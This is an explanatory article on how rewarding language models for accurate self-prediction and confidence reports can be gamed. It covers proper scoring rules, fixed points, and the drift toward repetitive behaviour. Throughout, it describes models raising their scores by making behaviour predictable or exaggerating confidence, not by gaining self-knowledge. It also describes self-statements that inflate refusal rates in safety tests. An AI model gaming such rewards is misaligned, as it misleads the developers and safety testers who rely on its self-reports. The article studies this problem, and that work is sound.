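# Self-fulfilling self-prediction and the gaming of self-assessment rewards

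## How models are rewarded for knowing themselves

A self-fulfilling self-prediction is a language model's statement about its own behavior that is accurate because making the statement, or being trained to make it, changed the behavior. The problem arises because developers have begun to reward models for accurate reports about themselves. A model can earn this reward by improving its self-knowledge, but also by becoming easier to describe or, when the report is about the quality of its answers, by giving answers whose quality is easy to predict.

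*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if models' self-reports were accurate, people could ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analyzing its internal workings. In everyday use, accurate self-reports also help people catch false answers, because a user knows to check an answer when the model's reported confidence is only 40%.

A language model is a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. We can therefore speak of the probability that a model will do a certain thing.

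After a first round of training on huge amounts of text, developers adjust the model's weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts paired with the responses they want and make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. Nobody has to write out the desired response, but training reinforces whatever raises the average reward, including behavior the developers did not intend.

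### Two things to reward

Self-prediction is a model's statement of what it would do, or how often, in a described situation. Binder and colleagues trained models to do this with supervised fine-tuning. They ran a model on ordinary prompts, such as a number sequence to continue, and recorded its outputs. Then they asked it hypothetical questions about the same prompts, such as whether its output would have been even or odd, or what the second character would have been. They asked about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the prompt. Training on 30,000 examples raised the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets absent from the training.

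The baseline for these accuracy figures always guesses the model's most common response to that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, guessing "even" is right 80% of the time without any knowledge of the particular prompt. Before training, the models predicted their own responses about as well as this baseline did.

Self-assessment is a model's statement of how good its own output is, or how likely it is to be correct. It is usually a number giving the model's confidence in its answer, and it is usually trained with reinforcement learning. This training is meant to address a defect in the standard reward for reasoning tasks, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that reward, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025)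 argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this teaches models to guess with confidence. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and then a confidence, and adds a score for the confidence to the reward for correctness. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines correctness and confidence in a similar way.

A reward for self-knowledge does not need an answer key. In *KnowRL* (2025), a model invents tasks that it should or should not be able to do, judges several times whether each is feasible, and is rewarded for judging consistently. This saves the cost of outside labels, but the judgments can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

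### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two easily confused qualities of stated confidence. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

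Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. They commonly measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect separation.

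Damani and colleagues report both for Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several paragraphs.

| Training reward and source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only; the model states a confidence when asked | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only; confidence taken from the probability of the answer's text | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
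| Correctness and confidence (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

A model that stated 100% confidence on every question would get the scores in the top row. Its confidence would exceed its 63% accuracy by 0.37, and would not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The probabilities in the middle row rank answers better than RLCR's stated confidence does, but they are calibrated almost as badly as the top row. RLCR does well on both ranking and calibration, with nearly the same accuracy. Its calibration is worse outside the training task, with an average error of 0.21 across six other datasets, but the model trained only for correctness averaged 0.46.

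### Scoring a stated probability

To reward a model for its stated confidence, a developer needs a rule that turns the stated number and the outcome into a score. Suppose the score is the probability that the model gave to whatever happened. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then score 0.58 on average by saying 0.7, 0.66 by saying 0.9, and 0.70, the highest possible average, by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing rule that encourages exaggeration.

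A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it states the probability it actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Both definitions assume that the forecaster does not influence the event, and much of what follows concerns that assumption. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. The two rules that matter most for language models are Brier's and the logarithmic rule, which dates from 1952.

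The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is negated when used as a reward, so an answer given with confidence q earns −(1 − q)² if right and −q² if wrong. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Both rewards have a maximum of zero. The Brier reward never falls below −1, but the log score has no lower bound, and a wrong answer at 100% confidence scores negative infinity. Developers may clip the log score in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a system that does this among those it reviews.

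Supervised fine-tuning also uses the log score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the log score is the negative of the loss developers ordinarily minimize when they train a language model. Using that loss to fine-tune a model to describe its own behavior therefore amounts to scoring its self-predictions with a proper scoring rule, even though there is no explicit reward.

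Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For each confidence, the model's average score is 0.7 times its score if the answer is right plus 0.3 times its score if the answer is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Brier, average | Log, right | Log, wrong | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
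| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

Under both the Brier and log scores, a model does best on average by reporting its confidence honestly. The Brier score penalizes overstating by 0.2 and understating by 0.2 equally, while the log score penalizes the overstatement more.

### The best score an honest forecaster can reach

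The honest forecaster in the table still loses 0.21 points on average under Brier. No amount of honesty or skill in reporting removes that loss, because it comes from the event itself. Write p for the true probability of the event. The expected Brier reward for stating q is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It vanishes when q = p, leaving −p(1 − p), the best expected score for an event of probability p. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero again gives q = p, so the best expected score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the negative of the event's entropy, the standard measure in information theory of how uncertain an outcome is.

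| Probability of the event | Best expected Brier reward | Best expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are worst for a coin flip and reach zero only for events that are certain to happen or certain not to. (Gneiting and Raftery define the Brier score with one squared term for each of the two outcomes, which doubles the figures without changing the pattern.) Every strictly proper scoring rule offers its best attainable score at p = 0 or p = 1. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a rule is strictly proper only if its best expected score is a strictly convex function of p, which means a bowl-shaped curve that is highest at one or both ends.

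The formula also helps in interpreting experimental results. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA. A model with that accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence on every question would have an average Brier score of 0.235, where lower is better. The RLCR model scored 0.21 because it could tell some of the easy questions from the hard ones, an ability called discrimination.

A raw score is a poor measure of skill when forecasters face different events. A rain forecaster in a desert will outscore an equally good colleague in a city with changeable weather. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across different situations confuses how predictable the events are with how well the forecasters predict them. Meteorologists can correct for this because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

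### Forecasters who can influence the event

The whole theory depends on that last point. In a 1956 paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of what makes a scoring rule proper. He assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*), where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Most later work takes this condition for granted.

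In a letter written 25 years later, McCarthy (1981) described the original problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. The weatherman can run experiments, at some cost to himself, to learn more about tomorrow's weather, but he cannot change it. The letter then considers a business whose results depend entirely on what one contractor does. McCarthy conjectured that no payment scheme short of selling the contractor the business would fully motivate him.

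A model that forecasts its own behavior, or whether an answer it has just written is correct, can also influence the outcome it forecasts. It can do this within a single response by choosing an answer whose result is easy to predict. It can also do this during training, because the same weights produce the report and the behavior, so an update that changes one is likely to change the other. The model doesn't need to plan any of this. If responses that happen to be more predictable score better, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent.

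Strictly proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty once predictions affect outcomes. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that such a rule can then give an expert a reason to manipulate the world. How far language models do anything similar is an empirical question, but Binder and colleagues noticed that training a model to predict itself changed its behavior slightly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior also changed the behavior they were supposed to predict.

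Training can bring a model's report and its behavior into agreement by changing either one. Suppose a model reports that it would pick the cautious option in some situation 90% of the time, but it actually does so 70% of the time. Its expected Brier reward is −0.25. If training corrects the report to 70% and leaves the behavior alone, the expected reward rises to −0.21. If training instead leaves the report alone and shifts the behavior until the model picks the cautious option 90% of the time, the expected reward rises to −0.09. Calibration is perfect in both cases, but only in the first does the model describe more accurately the behavior that people were asking about. The reward depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so it doesn't show whether the report or the behavior changed, and in this example it is higher when the behavior did.

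## Self-predictions that make themselves true

To tell whether a self-prediction made itself true, we need to know what the model would have done without it. Suppose a model picks the cautious option half the time when nobody asks it for a prediction. When someone does ask, it predicts that it will always pick the cautious option, and then it does. The prediction is accurate only because the model made it. If the model always picked the cautious option even when nobody asked, the same prediction would be ordinary self-knowledge.

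A self-prediction is self-fulfilling if it matches the model's behavior and the match is closer because the prediction, or the training that produced it, affected that behavior. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition, which counts any prediction that is still accurate after it has had its effect. A reader objected that this would include predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, which will happen whether or not anyone predicts it, and a co-author conceded the point.

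### How a prediction reaches the behavior

A model's prediction about its own behavior can affect that behavior. If a user asks how likely the model is to refuse a request and then makes the request, the predicted likelihood is part of the model's input and can make a matching response more probable. The weights don't change, and the effect disappears if the user makes the request in a new conversation. Researchers can therefore measure the effect by running the same request with and without the prediction.

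The effect could also build up over time. In the discussion under *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, imagines a person who often asks a predictor what they will do, then does what it predicts when possible. This makes the person slightly more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and its next predictions are easier to follow. The two settle into an unintended pattern. A model that rereads its own predictions would fill both roles, but this is a thought experiment, and how closely real models follow their own predictions is an open question.

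Training a model to predict its behavior can also change that behavior directly, as *Strangers to Themselves* found, because the same weights produce both. If a model learns to state that it picks the cautious option 70% of the time, and the same training lowers the actual rate from 70% to 60%, the training has made the prediction false. The prediction is self-fulfilling only if the behavior shifts toward it. Unlike the effect of reading a prediction, this shift persists when nobody asks the model for a prediction. Measuring it requires a comparison with a copy of the model that received the same amount of training on unrelated text, since almost any fine-tuning changes behavior a little.

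A reward for accuracy can reinforce the predicted behavior as well as the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that it will pick the cautious option, then chooses within the same response. It scores far better if it picks the cautious option, so training will make that option more frequent just because it matches the prediction.

In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) worked out how such a reward affects a person who chooses freely. Their example is a worker who takes photographs for a crowdsourcing project. The day before, she declares how likely she is to work in the daytime or at night, and a proper scoring rule determines her bonus. Working in the daytime is worth 10 to her if it is sunny, 5 if it is cloudy and 0 if it rains. Working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8 in the same weather. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%.

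If the largest possible bonus is 5, her best plan is to work in the daytime unless it rains, and to declare a 90% chance of daytime work. She could have chosen the same plan without a bonus. If the largest possible bonus is 10, her best plan is to declare 100% and work in the daytime whatever the weather, because on a rainy day she gives up 8 to collect 10. Her prediction is perfectly accurate, but it no longer reflects her preferences about the weather.

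Oka and colleagues consider this a success, because the organizer wants to know how many photographers will turn up and has little interest in what they would otherwise have done. They prove that a reward makes the worker's best declaration self-fulfilling in every case if and only if the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule. A researcher who asks a model about its behavior usually cares more about what the model would otherwise have done.

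### Two accurate predictions, one better paid

If a model states probability q for a behavior, we can write f(q) for the behavior's actual probability once the statement has had its effect. A fixed point is a value of q for which f(q) = q, so the prediction is still accurate after it has influenced the behavior. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that at least one fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the stated probability never cause sudden jumps in the behavior's probability. There can also be several fixed points.

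Suppose a model picks the cautious option half the time, unless it has stated a probability of 0.9 or more that it will pick that option. In that case it treats the statement as an instruction and always picks the cautious option. This f jumps at 0.9, but it still has two fixed points, 0.5 and 1.

| Stated probability | Actual probability | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
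| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Predictions of 0.5 and 1 are both accurate, but predicting 1 scores 0.25 higher because it makes the behavior certain. The prediction of 1 is self-fulfilling, since the model's rate is 50% when nobody asks for a prediction. Even a slightly inaccurate prediction of 0.9 scores far higher than the accurate 0.5.

The Brier score is symmetric between an event and its opposite. Treutlein and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule with this symmetry, the fixed point farther from 0.5 always scores higher. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. The expected Brier reward is −0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and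 −0.24 for the 60% forecast. Among these honest forecasts, the two closer to certainty therefore score higher, and they score the same even though a run is unlikely under one and likely under the other.

Other proper rules do favor one outcome. Suppose a developer adds one point to the Brier reward whenever the event happens. The rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster who can't influence the event can't earn the point by misreporting. But a forecaster who can influence the event now gets the highest expected reward, among fixed points, at the one where the event is most likely. RLCR's extra reward for correct answers is a bonus of this kind, and it favors an event that developers want.

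Whether a model ends up at the higher-scoring fixed point depends on how it learns. A commenter on *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) argues that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, moves a predictor toward the data it observes. The predictor stops at the first fixed point it reaches, without comparing it with others. In the example above, a model that first states 0.3 would see itself pick the cautious option half the time and learn to state 0.5, while a model that first states 0.95 would end up at 1. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded behavior works this way. Reinforcement learning can favor the higher-scoring fixed point because it tries different statements and scores each one after the statement has affected the behavior.

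### When an inaccurate prediction scores best

An honest prediction can lose to a dishonest one even if there is only one fixed point. Chan studied a simple model in which the probability of the event drifts toward the forecast:

f(q) = αq + (1 − α)p.

Here p is the probability without any influence, and α is the strength of the influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (the actual probability equals the stated one). Suppose p = 0.7 and α = 0.25. Raising the stated probability by ten percentage points then raises the actual probability by 2.5 points, and the only fixed point is 0.7. The average Brier reward again consists of a loss from error and a loss from unpredictability, but the loss from unpredictability is now f(q)(1 − f(q)), so the stated probability affects both losses.

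| Stated probability | Actual probability | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | −0.2050 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | −0.2100 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.0506 | 0.1744 | −0.2250 |

The best-scoring statement is 0.8, although the model then picks the cautious option only 72.5% of the time. A statement of 0.9 is wrong by 15 percentage points but scores as well as the honest report. A small exaggeration carries almost no penalty for inaccuracy, because the Brier score squares the error, while the gain from being more predictable grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. A small enough exaggeration therefore always improves the score, unless the honest report is exactly 0.5 or the statement has no influence on the model's choice.

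For the Brier score, the error in the best report is α(q − 0.5) whenever that report lies strictly between 0 and 1. The largest possible error is α/2, or 12.5 points when α = 0.25. At that α, a model whose honest answer is 83% would score best by claiming certainty, even though it would then pick the cautious option 87.5% of the time. The log score penalizes false certainty more severely, and Treutlein and colleagues find that its errors reach only about 5 points at the same α.

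Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem altogether. For any rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an f whose only fixed point is that probability and under which some other report scores higher. The proof starts with a forecaster whose every prediction makes itself true. Every prediction is then a fixed point, and some more extreme prediction must score higher than the given one. Weakening the influence of predictions very slightly leaves the given probability as the only fixed point but barely changes the scores, so the more extreme prediction still scores higher. If we draw f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

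Treutlein and colleagues compare the forecaster to a trader who owns many securities that pay out if a candidate wins an election. The trader would buy a few more at a loss if the purchase improved the candidate's chances, because the securities they already own would gain value. The trader therefore stops buying only at a price higher than the probability they assign to the candidate winning.

The photographer's best prediction was always honest because she chooses her action separately from her declaration. Whatever she plans to do, declaring it truthfully gives her the best bonus. Chan's forecaster, however, can influence the event only through the forecast, and has to exaggerate to have any effect. If a model's predictions affect its behavior only because the model reads them, that influence may therefore show up as miscalibration, whereas a reward that reinforces the behavior directly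 can leave the calibration perfect.

### How much a better scoring rule can do

For events with two outcomes, a suitable rule can bring the best report as close to honesty as we like, provided that we know a limit on how strongly the prediction influences the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show this using the curve G(q), the best expected score for an event of probability q. The error in the best report is

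q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q) / G″(q),

again for reports strictly between 0 and 1. The factor f′(q) is the strength of the influence. The slope G′(q) measures how much the forecaster gains by shifting the event, and the curvature G″(q) measures the penalty for misreporting. We want a curve that bends sharply compared with its slope. An exponential curve does this everywhere, because for G(q) = e^(Kq) the ratio of slope to curvature is always 1/K. If the influence is never stronger than 0.25, setting K to 25 keeps the error within one percentage point.

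However, the rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. With K = 25, the same small misreport is penalized about 65 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2, and nearly 500 million times as heavily near 0.9 as near 0.1. A model trained on such a score would have little incentive to be accurate about improbable events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential curve is also highest at q = 1, so if there are several fixed points, the forecaster is rewarded most for the one that makes the event most likely.

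Even this solution fails when there are three or more outcomes. Every scoring rule then leaves some error, and when the forecast's influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down a single line, and a rule can bend sharply along all of it. With three, a forecast can also move sideways, along a contour where the best expected score stays the same. To deter small sideways misreports, every contour would have to curve very tightly, but the contours are nested, so the outer ones have to be long and fairly flat. This limits how useful scoring rules are for self-prediction, because many questions about a model's behavior have more than two answers, such as which of five options it would choose.

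Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, using the Brier score and 948 randomly generated linear functions for f. The distance between the best report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. If the error affects only two of the outcomes equally, a distance of 0.10 means that each is off by about seven percentage points. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this toy setting. The random functions aren't modeled on any particular forecaster, so we can't use these figures to estimate the error in a language model's reports. That error depends on how strongly the model's predictions influence its behavior.

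### People who do what they predicted

Psychologists have measured this influence in humans. In Steven Sherman's 1980 experiment, people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About half predicted that they would. When they were asked later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% in a group that had made no prediction. Sherman described such prediction errors as self-erasing, because predicting moved people's behavior toward what they had predicted. The predictions were still too high by just under 20 percentage points, but without this effect the gap would have been about 45.

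Later researchers call this the question-behavior effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests with nearly 55,000 participants. Each test compared people who had answered questions about a future behavior with people who hadn't. The average effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If half of the comparison group performed a behavior, this effect would raise the share to roughly 61%. Small studies with large effects were overrepresented, a sign that journals had published successes more readily than failures. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.15, which would raise the share from 50% to about 57%.

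| Group of tests | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Questions asking for a prediction | 0.29 |
| Questions asking for an intention | 0.12 |
| Behavior measured in the laboratory | 0.38 |
| Behavior measured in the field | 0.17 |
| Health behaviors | 0.29 |
| Risky or undesirable behaviors | −0.05 |

Questions about predictions seem to have worked better than questions about intentions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviors, and it faded with time. The average effect on risky behaviors was indistinguishable from zero, but some studies found that people ate less fatty food after answering questions about it, and others found that illegal drug use increased. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* (2019) cites a study in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol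 consumption by 18% a year later.

The practical value of the effect is disputed. In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compare the meta-analysis with another review that reached a different conclusion, and judge that the case for using such questions in public health is currently limited. The cause is also unclear. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the several explanations they tested, including that people act on their predictions to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency.

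This evidence shows that asking people to predict their own behavior can change it, but it is weaker evidence that people move toward their individual predictions. Most of the tests compare the average behavior of two groups. People tend to predict that they will do the desirable thing, so a question that only reminded them of it would produce much the same result as a prediction they tried to fulfill. People also remember their predictions for weeks, whereas a language model normally starts each conversation without a record of the last, so the closest parallel is a model whose prediction is still in the conversation when it acts.

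### Predicting and deciding

When a person says "I'm going to help", they are often stating a decision, and there is nothing suspicious about them carrying it out. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has an example that shows how a decision differs from a forecast. A man goes around town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match what's in the basket, the list is wrong, whereas if the man's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought.

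We can apply this test to training without deciding whether models have intentions. When a model's self-prediction and behavior disagree, we can check which one training corrects. Fine-tuning on records of past behavior is meant to correct the prediction, as with the detective's list. If a reward reinforces behavior for matching the prediction, the prediction works like the shopper's list, even if the developer wanted a detective's list.

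In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman argues that an intention is itself a belief about what one will do, and that it makes itself true because people want to act in ways they understand and expect. Rewarding a model for accurate self-prediction can have a similar effect, since actions that fit its predictions become more frequent. Velleman's theory explains why such predictions can be reliable, but it gives no reason to think they describe how the model would have behaved otherwise.

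Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) discusses a gambler who has resolved to stop. If he asks himself whether he will gamble tonight, he can answer by reaffirming his decision, or he can look at how often he has broken such resolutions before. A friend considering lending him money needs to hear about his record. Developers who ask a model how often it gives in to pressure are in the friend's position. A sincere-sounding "I won't" is of little use to them unless it changes what the model later does.

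### Kept promises and spoiled measurements

Sometimes we want a prediction to change the behavior. Suppose a model refuses a certain dangerous request 80% of the time, but 99% of the time after stating that it will refuse. Within that conversation, the statement works as a commitment that the model almost always keeps. The user wanted assurance, the predicted behavior is desirable, and the statement is still in the context when the request arrives. But a safety tester who applies the 99% figure to the public will be badly misled, because ordinary users don't ask for a prediction first, and one in five such requests from them will succeed.

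Suppose that a model says it tends to lose count in long lists, and then loses count. If it makes this mistake 40% of the time whether or not it mentions the problem, the announcement is a useful warning. If it makes the mistake 10% of the time without the announcement and 40% of the time after it, the announcement has caused most of the errors it describes. With the announcement, the error rate is the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by running the task without it. People who ask a model about a fault don't want it to commit to that fault. Similarly, people who ask a worker for a completion date don't want the worker to delay the project so that it finishes on that date, a case that Oka and colleagues take from earlier work.

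Training can also cause such a change by accident. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to predict its own behavior. It picked the cautious option 70% of the time before the training, and afterwards it picks that option 85% of the time and predicts 85%. If a copy trained on unrelated text stays at 70%, the prediction is self-fulfilling. Nobody intended the change, and the model never pursued accuracy as a goal, but the definition depends only on what caused the match. If the copy also rises to 85%, perhaps because both received the same safety training, the prediction only describes the new behavior.

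In either case, the 85% correctly describes the fine-tuned model, and a developer who plans to release that model can use it. But if the developer fine-tuned a copy to learn about a model already in public use, the 85% is wrong for the public model, which still picks the cautious option 70% of the time.

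## Why the reward favors predictable behavior

When a reward for self-prediction changes a model's behavior, it tends to make that behavior less varied. A model that does the same thing every time is easy to predict, so rewarding accurate self-predictions indirectly rewards repetition.

The argument has three premises. The best score a self-prediction can earn rises as the behavior becomes less varied. The reward affects the weights that produce the behavior. And reducing variety is easier than gaining self-knowledge. If all three are true, we should expect training to make the model blander unless something, such as another reward, counteracts this.

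The math proves only that more predictable behavior allows higher self-prediction scores. With a log score, the best possible expected score rises as the behavior's entropy falls. If the reward instead counts correct guesses, a model that knows only the probabilities of its possible behaviors can't expect to be right more often than its most common behavior occurs.

The reward affects behavior directly if it reinforces the predicted action along with the prediction. If developers instead compare the predictions with a fixed record of past behavior, the reward can affect behavior only as a side effect.

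Experiments are needed to tell whether a model can more easily reduce the variety in its behavior or improve its self-knowledge. The exception is a model whose estimates of its own probabilities are already exact, because it can score higher only by changing its behavior.

### Ten ways to open a story

Suppose a model opens its stories with one of ten equally likely words, and we reward it for predicting which word it will use. Because each pick is random, it can't be right more than 10% of the time, even with perfect information about its own probabilities. If it always opens with "Once", it can be right 100% of the time, and its best log score rises from −2.30 to 0. A smaller shift also helps. If the model uses "Once" 28% of the time and the other nine words 8% each, it can be right 28% of the time.

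Training can create this habit from a slight accidental preference. Suppose the model happens to predict "Once" 19% of the time and each of the other words 9% of the time. A story that opens with "Once" then matches the prediction 19% of the time, and any other story only 9%. If the reward reinforces the story as well as the prediction, the model will open with "Once" more often. Predicting "Once" will then be correct more often, so training will reinforce that prediction too, and stories that open with "Once" will match it even more often.

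Any of the ten words, even a misspelled one, would earn the same perfect score, so the accuracy reward doesn't measure whether the new habit is good. A second reward for story quality may not help either, because developers usually grade each response separately. A single story that opens with "Once" is fine, and only someone who reads many of the stories will notice that they all start the same way.

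### Randomness and dependence on the prompt

A model's behavior can become more predictable by becoming less random or by depending less on the details of the prompt. Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Users ask each of them for stories in ten equally common genres.

| Model | Randomness | Dependence on the prompt | Best accuracy if the predictor knows the genre | Best accuracy if it doesn't |
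|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of ten words at random | 2.30 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Has a different fixed word for each genre | 0 | 2.30 | 100% | 10% |
| Always uses the same word | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The numbers in the second and third columns come from a standard identity in information theory. If X is the prompt and Y is the response, then

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y).

The total variety of the responses, H(Y), is the entropy that remains once we know the prompt, plus the information the prompt gives about the response. The first two models have the same total variety, but in one it comes from randomness and in the other it comes from the prompt.

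Removing randomness raises the best score any predictor can reach. Making the behavior depend less on the prompt doesn't raise that limit for a predictor that sees the prompt, but it makes the limit easier to reach because the predictor has less to know. For example, the model with a word for each genre can predict itself perfectly only if it can report all ten of its rules.

A model can be unable to predict itself even when its output involves no randomness. Suppose a developer sets a model to always write the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. We ask it to shuffle a deck of cards 200 times by a complicated rule and name the top card. It writes out each shuffle and always arrives at the same card. But if we ask it to predict the card immediately, without writing out the shuffles, it may do no better than chance, because it has to do a long computation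 in very few steps. The prediction would become easy if the model stopped following the rule and always named the ace of spades.

### Networks that predict their own activations

Researchers observed a similar simplification in small networks in 2024. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, sort small photographs into ten categories, or tell whether a film review was positive. They gave each network extra outputs, which had to predict the network's own activations, the numbers that its internal units compute for a given input. Training minimized

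L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)².

L_c is the loss on the main task, a is the list of n activations, â is the prediction of a, and the two w's set how much each task counts. Both â and a depend on the network's weights, so training could reduce the prediction error by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

On all three tasks, the networks became simpler than those trained only on the main task. Their final-layer weights were clustered more closely together, and their estimated number of effective parameters was lower. On the digits, the researchers tried four network sizes and five values of w_s, which sets how much self-prediction counts, with ten runs of each. The effective number of parameters generally fell further as w_s rose. Accuracy on the main task barely changed in most cases and improved slightly on the film reviews. But when self-prediction counted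 20 or 50 times as much as the main task, the two smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly.

A commenter on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers' post about this work, suggested that the networks might not be modeling themselves. A network could always predict that its activations are zero, and training could then shrink the activations until the prediction was nearly right. A simpler existing method shrinks activations without any prediction. The researchers replied that self-prediction had a more complex effect than shrinking activations, but that they had not yet compared the two methods.

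If the commenter is right, the experiment is weaker evidence that networks learn about themselves but a clear case of a network changing to fit a fixed guess. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) hypothesizes that networks simplify themselves to become easier to predict. The networks also only sorted inputs into categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a language model's responses would become less varied.

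### Rewards for agreeing with itself

Larger experiments have rewarded language models for giving consistent or confident answers. These rewards are only analogous to self-prediction rewards, since the model never states what it will do. They are still informative because the model can raise its reward by making its answers less varied.

The most common version of the reward uses a majority vote. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward of 1, so the developer doesn't need an answer key.

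| Probability of answering A | Average reward for A | Average reward for B | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 |

Once A is slightly more common than B, it earns more reward, so training makes it more common still. The reward doesn't depend on whether A is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

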